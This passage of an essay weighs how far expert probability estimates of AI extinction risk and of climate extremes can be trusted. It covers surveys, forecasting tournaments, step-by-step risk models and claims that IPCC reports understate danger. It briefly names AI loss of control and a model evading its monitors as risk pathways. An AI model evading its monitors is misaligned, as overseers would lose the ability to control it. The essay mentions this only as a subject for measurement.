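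This last fact largely removes the suspicion, but if people who can barely remember considering the subject give the same answer as everyone else, that answer can't reflect much expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* reports that many AI experts, though skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an almost identical question. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical.

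Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 5% figure is therefore three years old, and expectations of AI seem to have risen since. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that by 2050 AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of those problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

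*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts were asked about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. For 18 of the risks, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

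These numbers are for a much milder event than extinction, though they look far more alarming than a 5% chance of extinction. The study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a costly enough cyberattack would count even if it killed nobody. These thresholds in effect equate one death with $100,000, far below the value regulators in rich countries use.

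The 24 figures are also hard to combine. If 18 independent dangers each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), which few of the experts can have meant. The categories overlap (an AI that helped make a bioweapon could fall under two of them), but readers cannot tell by how much. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

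### Specialists and superforecasters

Knowing how AI works is a different skill from forecasting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people whose past predictions about world events had been unusually accurate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants spent four months on it and had incentives both to predict well and to write explanations that improved others' predictions.

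*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports on a tournament in which the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Only the superforecasters' figure would be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. The report documents large disagreements and "minimal convergence" after months of argument.

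By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Several concerned AI. For four benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
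| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters badly. The specialists came closer, but their forecasts on green technology are a reason for caution about concluding that they are also right about extinction. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists seem to expect more change in their own field than outsiders do, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI, where change was fast, but less accurate for carbon capture, where it was slow.

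Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk, so a government cannot settle the dispute about extinction by relying on the more accurate forecasters.

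One-year forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, the median predictions for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute later tried a smaller and more intensive format, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

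### Smaller questions, asked more often

One way around this impasse is to ask about events that would come before a catastrophe. In a 2025 pilot, the Institute and METR asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of forecasting or researching AI whether AI could soon speed up its own development. The 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues cites the pilot.

The main question in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) was how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple. Participants estimated the probability that "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. For example, it rises fourfold if a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance.

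The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, which included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained wide even when participants assumed a tenfold acceleration, because the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. Better measurements of AI progress would therefore resolve much of the disagreement about speed but little of it about harm.

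The 20% and 8% estimates are fragile, as METR acknowledges. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and on several questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth when ranked, so replacing one expert could have changed it substantially. An official who reads "20%" in an international report will probably assume it came from a larger group.

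The Institute now runs a bigger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys specialists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Karger and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the rest comes from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. An assessment that reported only the spread of experts' best guesses would omit this second source of uncertainty.

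Frequent surveys also quickly show when forecasts lag behind events. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open. On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do.

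The panel asked its members what share of the panel would, by 2030, choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute's report at first presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. The Institute changed the text after a reader objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The average predicted share can differ from the probability that the scenario occurs. If every member were certain that exactly 23 in 100 colleagues would choose the scenario, the average would be 23% even though nobody thought a majority could choose it.

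Experimental results can reduce disagreement among forecasters. In 2025, the organisation Active Site tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory biology. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate biological risks before and after seeing the results. The later estimates fell in a notably narrower range, according to the Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which may explain part of the change.

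### Multiplying the steps of a causal chain

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have happened too rarely to provide useful statistics by breaking them into steps. A 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first to do this on a large scale, combining the probabilities of smaller failures into the probability of a catastrophic failure of the plant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to do the same for AI and draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

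Suppose criminals use AI to try to black out a city for weeks (all the numbers here are invented). They have to find a flaw in the grid operator's network, break in, stay hidden, reach the control systems and do lasting damage. An analyst gives each step a 20% chance, provided that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. She admits that each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two:

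| Chance at each step | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 40% | About 1 in 100 |

If an estimate multiplies five probabilities and each could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of 32 in either direction, and the top of the range is about 1,000 times the bottom. The errors partly cancel if the analyst is too high on some steps and too low on others. They compound fully when the same mistake, such as misjudging how capable the AI is, pushes every step in the same direction.

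The calculation also goes wrong if she is right about the averages but forgets that the steps are connected. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the AI helps attackers little and each step succeeds 5% of the time, and a 25% chance that it helps them a lot and each step succeeds 65% of the time. The average for each step is still 20% (0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 65%). But the chance that all five succeed is 2.9% (0.75 × 0.05⁵ + 0.25 × 0.65⁵), about 90 times what she got by multiplying the averages. If the criminals make 100 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success rises from 3% to 25%.

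Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk treat the steps leading to an extreme outcome as independent. They think this is rarely justified because AI skills tend to improve together. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modellers could estimate the connection between each pair of steps, but five steps have ten pairs and ten steps have 45, and there is little data on any of them. Adding detail to a risk model can therefore make it less reliable even though it looks more precise.

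A model also covers only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of. Participants in the workshop suggested that many estimates are therefore lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government choose between safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe. Loss of control is especially hard to cover because there are no past cases from which to identify possible routes. Most of the models are also static, so they leave out defenders' reactions and changes in attackers' methods.

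The hardest problem is checking a model's estimates. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by running a trial to measure how much an AI helps novice hackers with one step of an attack. They can also build several models on different assumptions. Two models that disagree about the total damage may still agree on which safeguard would prevent the most, which may be all a minister needs to know.

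Few experts understand both AI and fields such as power grids, so some modellers have asked AI systems to play the part of experts. Jackson and colleagues note that it is circular to let such systems estimate their own dangers. Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts extinction question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and warns that their answers probably echo published surveys of experts. An assessor who treated these answers as new evidence would be counting the surveys twice.

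Because data are lacking, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors place each likelihood in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and write down the assumptions behind it. The analyst of the blackout could defend "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" much more easily than 1 in 3,125. Such bands would also separate the very small probabilities that the IPCC's lowest term groups together.

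### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) derives a further correction that very low probabilities need. If a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. A government wants to know the overall chance of the catastrophe, which also has to account for the possibility that the argument might contain an unnoticed mistake.

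Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The catastrophe can happen with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and these cases cannot both hold. The chance of the first is the chance that the argument is sound times the chance of catastrophe if it is, and the second works the same way. Adding them gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then:

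P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would leave the result almost unchanged.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results.

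To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, the three philosophers divide it into its theory, model and calculations. If the chances that these are good enough are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9% (invented figures), the whole argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound and a 1.2% chance of being flawed. If the risk given a flaw is again 1 in 1,000, the total risk rises to about 1 in 80,000.

A hidden mistake in most estimates could just as well mean that the danger is smaller than the report claims. But when the estimate is one in a billion, there is almost no room for a lower figure, so correcting an error will nearly always raise it. A second argument can help justify such a tiny probability if its possible flaws are unrelated to those of the first, which they would not be if both arguments relied on the same theory. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both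 are flawed is one in a million, and the total probability in the example falls to about two in a billion.

In estimates of AI risk, allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed matters most when the argument claims near-certainty. An argument that AI cannot cause extinction shows only that the risk is zero if the argument is sound. If there is a 5% chance that it is flawed, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is 0.5%. Similarly, an estimate of 99% falls to 71% if the argument behind it has a 30% chance of being flawed and the risk in that case is 5%. An estimate of 10% hardly changes unless the chance of a flaw is large.

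The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of the outcome if the argument fails, which is usually another guess. The formula can't turn that guess into a trustworthy probability, but it does show when a published probability is too low to believe.

### Whether to give governments a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates.

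One objection to basing AI policy on expert probabilities concerns legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and an expert's unexplained number does not provide one. Grace replies that every policy already relies on guesses about the future. A government that leaves AI unregulated has guessed that the danger is small enough to accept, usually without writing the guess down where anyone could challenge it. She is right that refusing to give a number leaves an implicit one in place. But that does not make a survey median any better than a minister's hunch, and Grace recommends treating survey results as rough estimates and a reason for more careful analysis.

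Their next premise is that a probability needs a basis, and that extinction from AI has none. Insurers estimate probabilities from the frequency of similar events, but nothing in history is similar enough. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but nobody has comparable laws for AI and the societies that use it. That leaves only subjective judgement. This is largely true of extinction as a whole, but less true of the steps that could lead to it. Researchers can measure whether AI helps a novice in a laboratory, or whether a model evades its monitors. Breaking the outcome into steps makes clear which of them have evidence behind them.

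Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record does not help, because nobody can measure skill at predicting very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none happens. The chance of seeing no disasters was 37% under the first forecast and 90% under the second, so the result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 2.5. Human extinction will never provide a single observation that anyone can use. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament supports their argument, because its organisers could not use forecasters' accuracy to tell who was right about long-term risk.

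Critics also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. This may well be true of some groups, such as the audience at Harvard. But the AI Impacts median did not depend on respondents who had thought hard about the subject, and forecasters' clearest known error on AI was to underestimate progress. Since the direction of the bias is uncertain, there is reason to widen the range but not to lower the estimate.

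Their case is very strong against a single figure such as 5%, which implies knowledge that nobody has. It is weaker against a range, because a range can show the uncertainty. The estimates of the two groups in the Institute's collaboration, for example, give a range of 0.12–20%. If a precaution would remove the danger entirely, a government whose threshold for acting is 0.1% should take it whichever group is right, but a government whose threshold is 1% has to decide which group to trust. If the precaution removed only a tenth of the danger, both thresholds would rise about tenfold, and the first government would face the same choice.

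## Whether consensus assessments understate extreme outcomes

Forecasters can publish estimates of 0.12% and 20% side by side because they don't have to endorse each other's figures. But scientists writing an assessment usually have to agree on one text. One group of historians, social scientists and climate researchers thinks that scientists tend to agree on a text that understates dangers.

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) hypothesize that scientists lean "toward cautious estimates", meaning less alarming ones, and call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Such scientists would make predictions that are too low more often than too high, whereas an unbiased forecaster, though often wrong too, would err in each direction about equally often. Their paper was partly a response to critics who accused climate scientists of exaggerating.

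Brysse and colleagues trace the bias mainly to qualities that scientists admire in one another, such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion. A prediction of disaster provokes emotion, which feels out of place in a research paper, so scientists want more evidence for it than for a less dramatic result. The usual 95% standard for statistical significance adds to the bias, because researchers who use it to avoid false positives will miss many real effects when data are scarce.

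Fear of public attack adds to this reluctance but cannot be the whole explanation, because the same reluctance appears in debates with no political stakes. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues favoured whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". People remember this case because the dramatic theory won, but many other dramatic theories were rightly met with the same resistance.

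### Arctic ozone and Antarctic ice

In January 1992 NASA scientists found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, which helps destroy ozone, far above the Arctic. On 3 February the agency warned that an ozone hole like Antarctica's could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds on which the key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared.

The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another federal agency hinted at "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Arctic ozone eventually fell to a record low in the winter of 2010–11.

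This was an over-prediction in a press release, so it cannot show that assessments understate anything. Brysse and colleagues use it to explain what scientists learned to fear. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested to them in a 2009 interview that scientists' best guesses about future climate were in many cases worse than the figures the IPCC had published. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC assessments, agreed that the reports had underplayed the more extreme possibilities. He thought authors had become more careful after industry vilified Ben Santer, who led the 1995 IPCC chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

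These interviews are the most direct evidence for the hypothesis because they describe a gap between what scientists believed and what they published. But they record the impressions of two people, neither of whom gave figures that anyone could check.

The other main case is the West Antarctic ice sheet in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. Parts of the ice were changing much faster than the models had simulated, and the authors had at least four options:

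- use the models anyway, with warnings
- try several simpler methods and publish all the results
- publish a range without faster ice flow and call it a probable lower bound
- publish that range as the projection, and explain in the text what it excluded

They took the last option, which is how 0.59 m became the top of the range. Brysse and colleagues consider this less alarming than the alternatives, but it was not obviously less alarming than the first option, since the models were underestimating ice loss. Those who gave interviews defended the decision as the best judgement possible at the time, and research on the simpler methods had not yet passed peer review. Rejecting the third option is harder to defend, because calling the range a lower bound would have required no new science, and planners who copied the table would have copied the warning too.

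### What everyone can sign

Members of the same group later studied assessments of acid rain, ozone and the ice sheet for a book, *Discerning Experts*, which they summarise in Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. They found no fraud and little reason to doubt the assessments overall, but found a strong wish to speak with one voice, which they call "univocality". Many scientists worry that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing.

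Suppose most experts think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts 1 to 10 as possible, so the group publishes that range. According to the book, this is roughly what happened with the ice sheet. Some experts thought it might disintegrate soon, some thought this might happen only in the distant future, and some would not estimate the near-term risk. Everyone agreed about the distant risk, so the IPCC reported that.

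A group's probability estimate depends on how it combines its members' views. Suppose ten experts assess the chance of a disaster that would kill one million people. Eight put it at 0.1% and two put it at 20%.

| How the group reports its view | Chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Average | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| The narrowest IPCC term all ten can sign, "unlikely" | 0–33% | 0–330,000 |

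The median would be 0.1% even if the two worried experts had said 90%. To find the geometric mean, the group converts each estimate to odds, the chance that the disaster happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds are about 0.001 for the eight experts and 0.25 for the two. Multiplying all ten odds and taking the tenth root gives 0.001^0.8 × 0.25^0.2, or about 0.003, which is a chance of 0.3%.

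Suppose eight of ten experts put the probability of an extreme outcome at 0.1% and the other two put it at 20%. The average, 4.1%, is the right figure for someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the majority is right and a 20% chance that the minority is (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 20%). But the two higher estimates determine nearly all of it. If the other eight experts found strong new evidence and cut their estimate to 0.001%, the average would fall only to 4.0%, while the geometric mean would drop from 0.3% to below 0.01%. Neither method is best in every case. A government that takes precautions when the probability reaches 1% would act if it received the average, but not if it received the median (0.1%) or the geometric mean (0.3%).

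The word "unlikely" hides disagreement among an assessment's authors. If eight authors put the probability of an extreme outcome at 0.1% and two put it at 20%, all ten can accept "unlikely", and an official who reads it won't learn about the higher estimates. The word does not itself understate the danger, because the top of the range it covers is higher than any author's estimate.

Agreement can also hide reassuring views. If eight experts said 20% and two said 0.1%, the median would be 20% and the average 16%, so reporting the median would make the danger look larger. This is less likely to matter for very rare outcomes, because estimates can't go below zero. If eight experts said 0.1% and two said zero, the average would still be 0.08%. When most experts consider an outcome very improbable, only alarmed dissent can change the average much, and a group that leaves it out will nearly always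 report a lower figure.

The book recommends that assessors stop treating consensus as a goal. If experts agree, the report can say so, and if they don't, it should explain why. The book also cautions that not every underestimate can be attributed to the pressures it describes.

### Bargaining over the summary

Governments approve an assessment only after scientists' habits and their efforts to agree on a text have shaped it, so it is easy to blame governments for omissions that the scientists made. For example, IPCC scientists chose to leave faster ice flow out of the 2007 sea-level range.

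IPCC delegates negotiate how summaries express certainty. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes the online session that approved the summary on physical science in 2021. Saudi Arabia's delegation repeatedly asked for calibrated terms or numbers, and pressed to delete statements where the authors could not supply them. It also objected to the word "unequivocally" in the finding on human influence. In the compromise, the finding referred to warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the whole climate system.

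Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean, rather than stating it as a fact. The authors explained that natural variability could mask the difference for a while, and kept their wording.

Both disputes concerned findings that were nearly certain. In the same session, governments approved the warning that a sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 could not be ruled out, which is among the most dramatic statements in the summary. This counts strongly against the view that line-by-line approval reliably removes extreme outcomes.

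A more plausible worry is that authors censor themselves. According to the chapter, they decide before the session that some statements are too contentious to get through it, and leave them in the full report, where few officials will look. People watching the negotiations can't see this happen.

Governments can also influence a report before anyone writes it. *Delays and Disagreements* (Merner, 2025) describes a session in Hangzhou where delegates edited the outlines for the IPCC's seventh assessment. They removed "maladaptation" and any mention of climate litigation, and rejected a proposal for plain-language summaries in each chapter. They also postponed a decision on an expert meeting about high-impact events and tipping points, although the IPCC co-hosted a workshop on the subject in Paris later that year. Merner works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for climate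 action, and was dismayed by much of this. But she reports that the physical science outline, which includes the chapter on high-impact events, largely kept its core concepts.

Researchers who want to know which governments weaken which findings depend heavily on outside reporters. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) recounts an argument in Bangkok over the panel's minutes, which do not name speakers. Germany, France and Belgium wanted more transparency. Saudi Arabia opposed recording how many delegations had supported a position, and India argued that the number did not matter under consensus. The panel postponed approving the minutes of three sessions.

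### The record of past projections

If climate scientists lean towards less alarming predictions, reality should have turned out worse than the IPCC projected more often than it turned out better. Brysse and colleagues collected several comparisons made between 2007 and 2009:

| IPCC projection | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year (2001) | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
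| Arctic summer sea ice (models used in 2007) | Less ice in 2007 than in the worst case | Too low |
| Warming since 1990 (2001) | 0.33°C in 16 years, within the projected range | Small |
| Warming (1990) | Less than projected | Too high |
| Sea-level rise (1990) | Below the median projection | Too high |

The IPCC's temperature projections are important evidence against a bias toward understatement. Temperature is the most politically charged quantity the IPCC projects, so if fear of critics led it to understate its findings, these projections should have been too low. Yet taken together, the projections in the second, third and fourth assessments were in line with what happened. On hurricanes, the IPCC's claims were slightly more forceful than those of a group of ten experts with a wide range of views.

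The evidence for understatement is better where the IPCC left out a source of warming. None of its projections up to 2009 included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although the frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Omitting a process that can only add to warming lowers the projected total, whatever the authors' motives.

Later research has weakened two of the paper's other examples. The paper noted that carbon dioxide emissions were following the highest scenarios, which seemed to fit the pattern of underestimation. Researchers now consider the highest scenario used in the IPCC's last assessment implausible. The paper also criticized the IPCC for making little use of an experiment that put the chance of climate sensitivity exceeding 8°C at nearly 5%. In 2021 the IPCC judged that sensitivity was very likely below 5°C, so its earlier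 reluctance to pursue that dramatic result looks reasonable.

In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. In the volume's summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were "medium" or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". Terms from the ends of the scales made up at most 8% in any part of the volume. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" and attribute it to the IPCC's guidelines, the complexity of the subject and political attacks.

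The count shows that the IPCC seldom expresses near-certainty about individual findings. Nobody compared the grades with the evidence, so the count can't establish whether the IPCC should have expressed near-certainty more often. The count also leaves out the IPCC's firmest findings, which are stated as facts without a calibrated term such as "likely". IPCC authors also choose how wide to make their ranges, so the same evidence can support a narrow "likely" range or a wider "very likely" one.

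For rare outcomes, the count may even rank chapters in the wrong order. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's advice to report the tails produces more findings with weak grades. A chapter that describes five poorly understood catastrophes will therefore seem more cautious by this count than a chapter that ignores them. Their paper rightly treats whether the IPCC understates the size of climate change as a separate question.

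The IPCC's most famous mistake was an exaggeration. Its 2007 assessment stated that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035, but the intended date was about three centuries later. Scientists who demanded extra evidence for every dramatic claim would have caught the error.

### High warming and high emissions

The understatement may come from what scientists choose to study. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers neglect warming of 3°C or more and have barely examined whether it could cause societies to collapse. They cite text-mining studies, one of which Kemp co-wrote, that found IPCC reports mention high temperatures less often than the likelihood of those temperatures would justify. They partly blame a scientific culture of avoiding drama, which they say the IPCC's consensus process makes worse.

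They also offer a simpler explanation, which may account for most of the pattern. In 2015 governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C, and asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C. Researchers studied the temperatures governments were asking about.

People who warn that assessments understate extreme outcomes can overstate them. Kemp and colleagues, for example, give an 18% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's likely range, which leaves only about 17% above 4°C if the remaining probability is split evenly above and below the range.

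Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that scientists already give catastrophe a great deal of attention. They found that about half of the mentions of emissions scenarios in the IPCC's recent volumes on impacts were of RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, in which the world burns far more coal. They consider these scenarios implausible. They also warned that exaggerated fears have done harm before, citing the panic over population growth in the 1960s and 1970s that contributed to China's one-child policy.

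In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued that counting mentions of a scenario is a poor way to measure how much researchers have studied catastrophe. The two counts are compatible. Under SSP5-8.5, the IPCC's central estimate of mid-century warming is about 2.4°C, so a study of that period can use this extreme emissions scenario and never discuss 4°C. Research can therefore exaggerate future emissions while neglecting what very high temperatures would do to people.

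They also argued that disaster could arise at any of five stages, from emissions to society's response, and that even a 99% chance of avoiding it at each stage leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.99⁵). The arithmetic is correct, but the 1% chance of disaster at each stage is an assumption. If failures at different stages tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than 5% and could be as low as 1%.

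Other published responses were friendlier. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) supported the research but feared that it could make climate change seem unsolvable and discourage action. In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues agreed with another correspondent that the research should build on existing work. These concerns about how to present catastrophe are reasonable, but they don't show how likely it is.

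Later work supports much of what Burgess and colleagues argued about emissions. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, they judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends.

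Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that the scenario's designers meant it as a worst case, taken from around the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. Many people went on to present it as "business as usual", although the average scenario without new policies led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, much less than RCP8.5. Climate science is supposedly biased towards understatement, but here expected warming was overstated on a large scale because energy modellers and climate scientists failed to make clear to each other that RCP8.5 was a worst case.

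High warming is possible even without extreme emissions. Hausfather and colleagues calculate that a scenario close to current policies leads to median warming of 2.8°C by 2100, with about a 2% chance of 4°C or more because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. This supports Kemp's argument that emissions alone do not determine the danger, and it gives officials a probability they can use.

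The new scenarios come without probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues designed the highest to be "as high as plausible", and they acknowledge that plausibility is a subjective judgement. Roger Pielke, one of the three who replied to Kemp, already thinks that people are misusing this scenario, and in *Fool Us Once* (2026) he argues that they will use it to bring RCP8.5 back into climate policy. When a worst case has no stated probability, people can easily start treating it as a forecast again.

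### Telling bias from ordinary error

A run of errors in one direction can happen by chance. Suppose an unbiased panel makes five independent projections, each equally likely to be too high or too low. The chance that all five are too low is 1 in 32 (0.5⁵), so such a run would be decent evidence of bias. If the errors share causes, so that the five projections amount to only two independent ones, the chance rises to 1 in 4.

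Many of the quantities that climate scientists project share causes. When the ocean absorbs more heat than expected, the water expands and sea level also rises more than expected. Several of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite use overlapping data, and most include sea level, so the number of reviews that find an underestimate can overstate the number of separate underestimates.

The choice of cases matters too. Brysse and colleagues relied on projections that other scientists had later checked, which they acknowledge are a small share of all projections. Scientists are more likely to check a projection after a surprise, such as the record loss of Arctic ice in 2007. A fair test would list every projection in an old report before looking at any outcomes, then count how many outcomes fell above and below the published ranges.

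Even a consistent lean would not reveal its cause. If a change is speeding up, a panel that relies on data a few years old will underestimate it without any reluctance to alarm people. The three explanations that involve human behaviour predict different things:

| Possible cause | Where the understatement should appear | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' norms | In individual papers as well as assessments | Historical examples, such as the dinosaur debate |
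| The search for a text all can sign | In the published text but not in authors' private estimates | The decision on ice in 2007 and a few interviews |
| Government approval | In the approved summary but not in the scientists' final draft | Disputes over wording, mostly about near-certain findings |

The second explanation has the best support, because the calculation shows how it works and the 2007 case is an example of it. But nearly all the evidence concerns trends that instruments measure every year, and Brysse and colleagues left extreme tails to later research. The fact that a rare event hasn't happened is weak evidence about its probability, so researchers would have to study how assessment authors reach their judgements, for example by comparing their private estimates with the published text.

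The meteorologist Paul Higgins goes further than this evidence allows. In *How Trustworthy Are Scientific Assessments of Climate Change?*, he states that assessments underestimate the risk because of a preference for caution, the difficulty of including outcomes with unknown likelihoods and the desire for universal agreement. He also considers the assessments highly credible. These views are consistent if the assessments are accurate about what they include but understate the risk because of what they leave out.

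### Which way AI assessments might lean

Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's report line by line, so if either report understates extreme outcomes, bargaining over the summary is not the reason. The writers could still face pressure in other ways.

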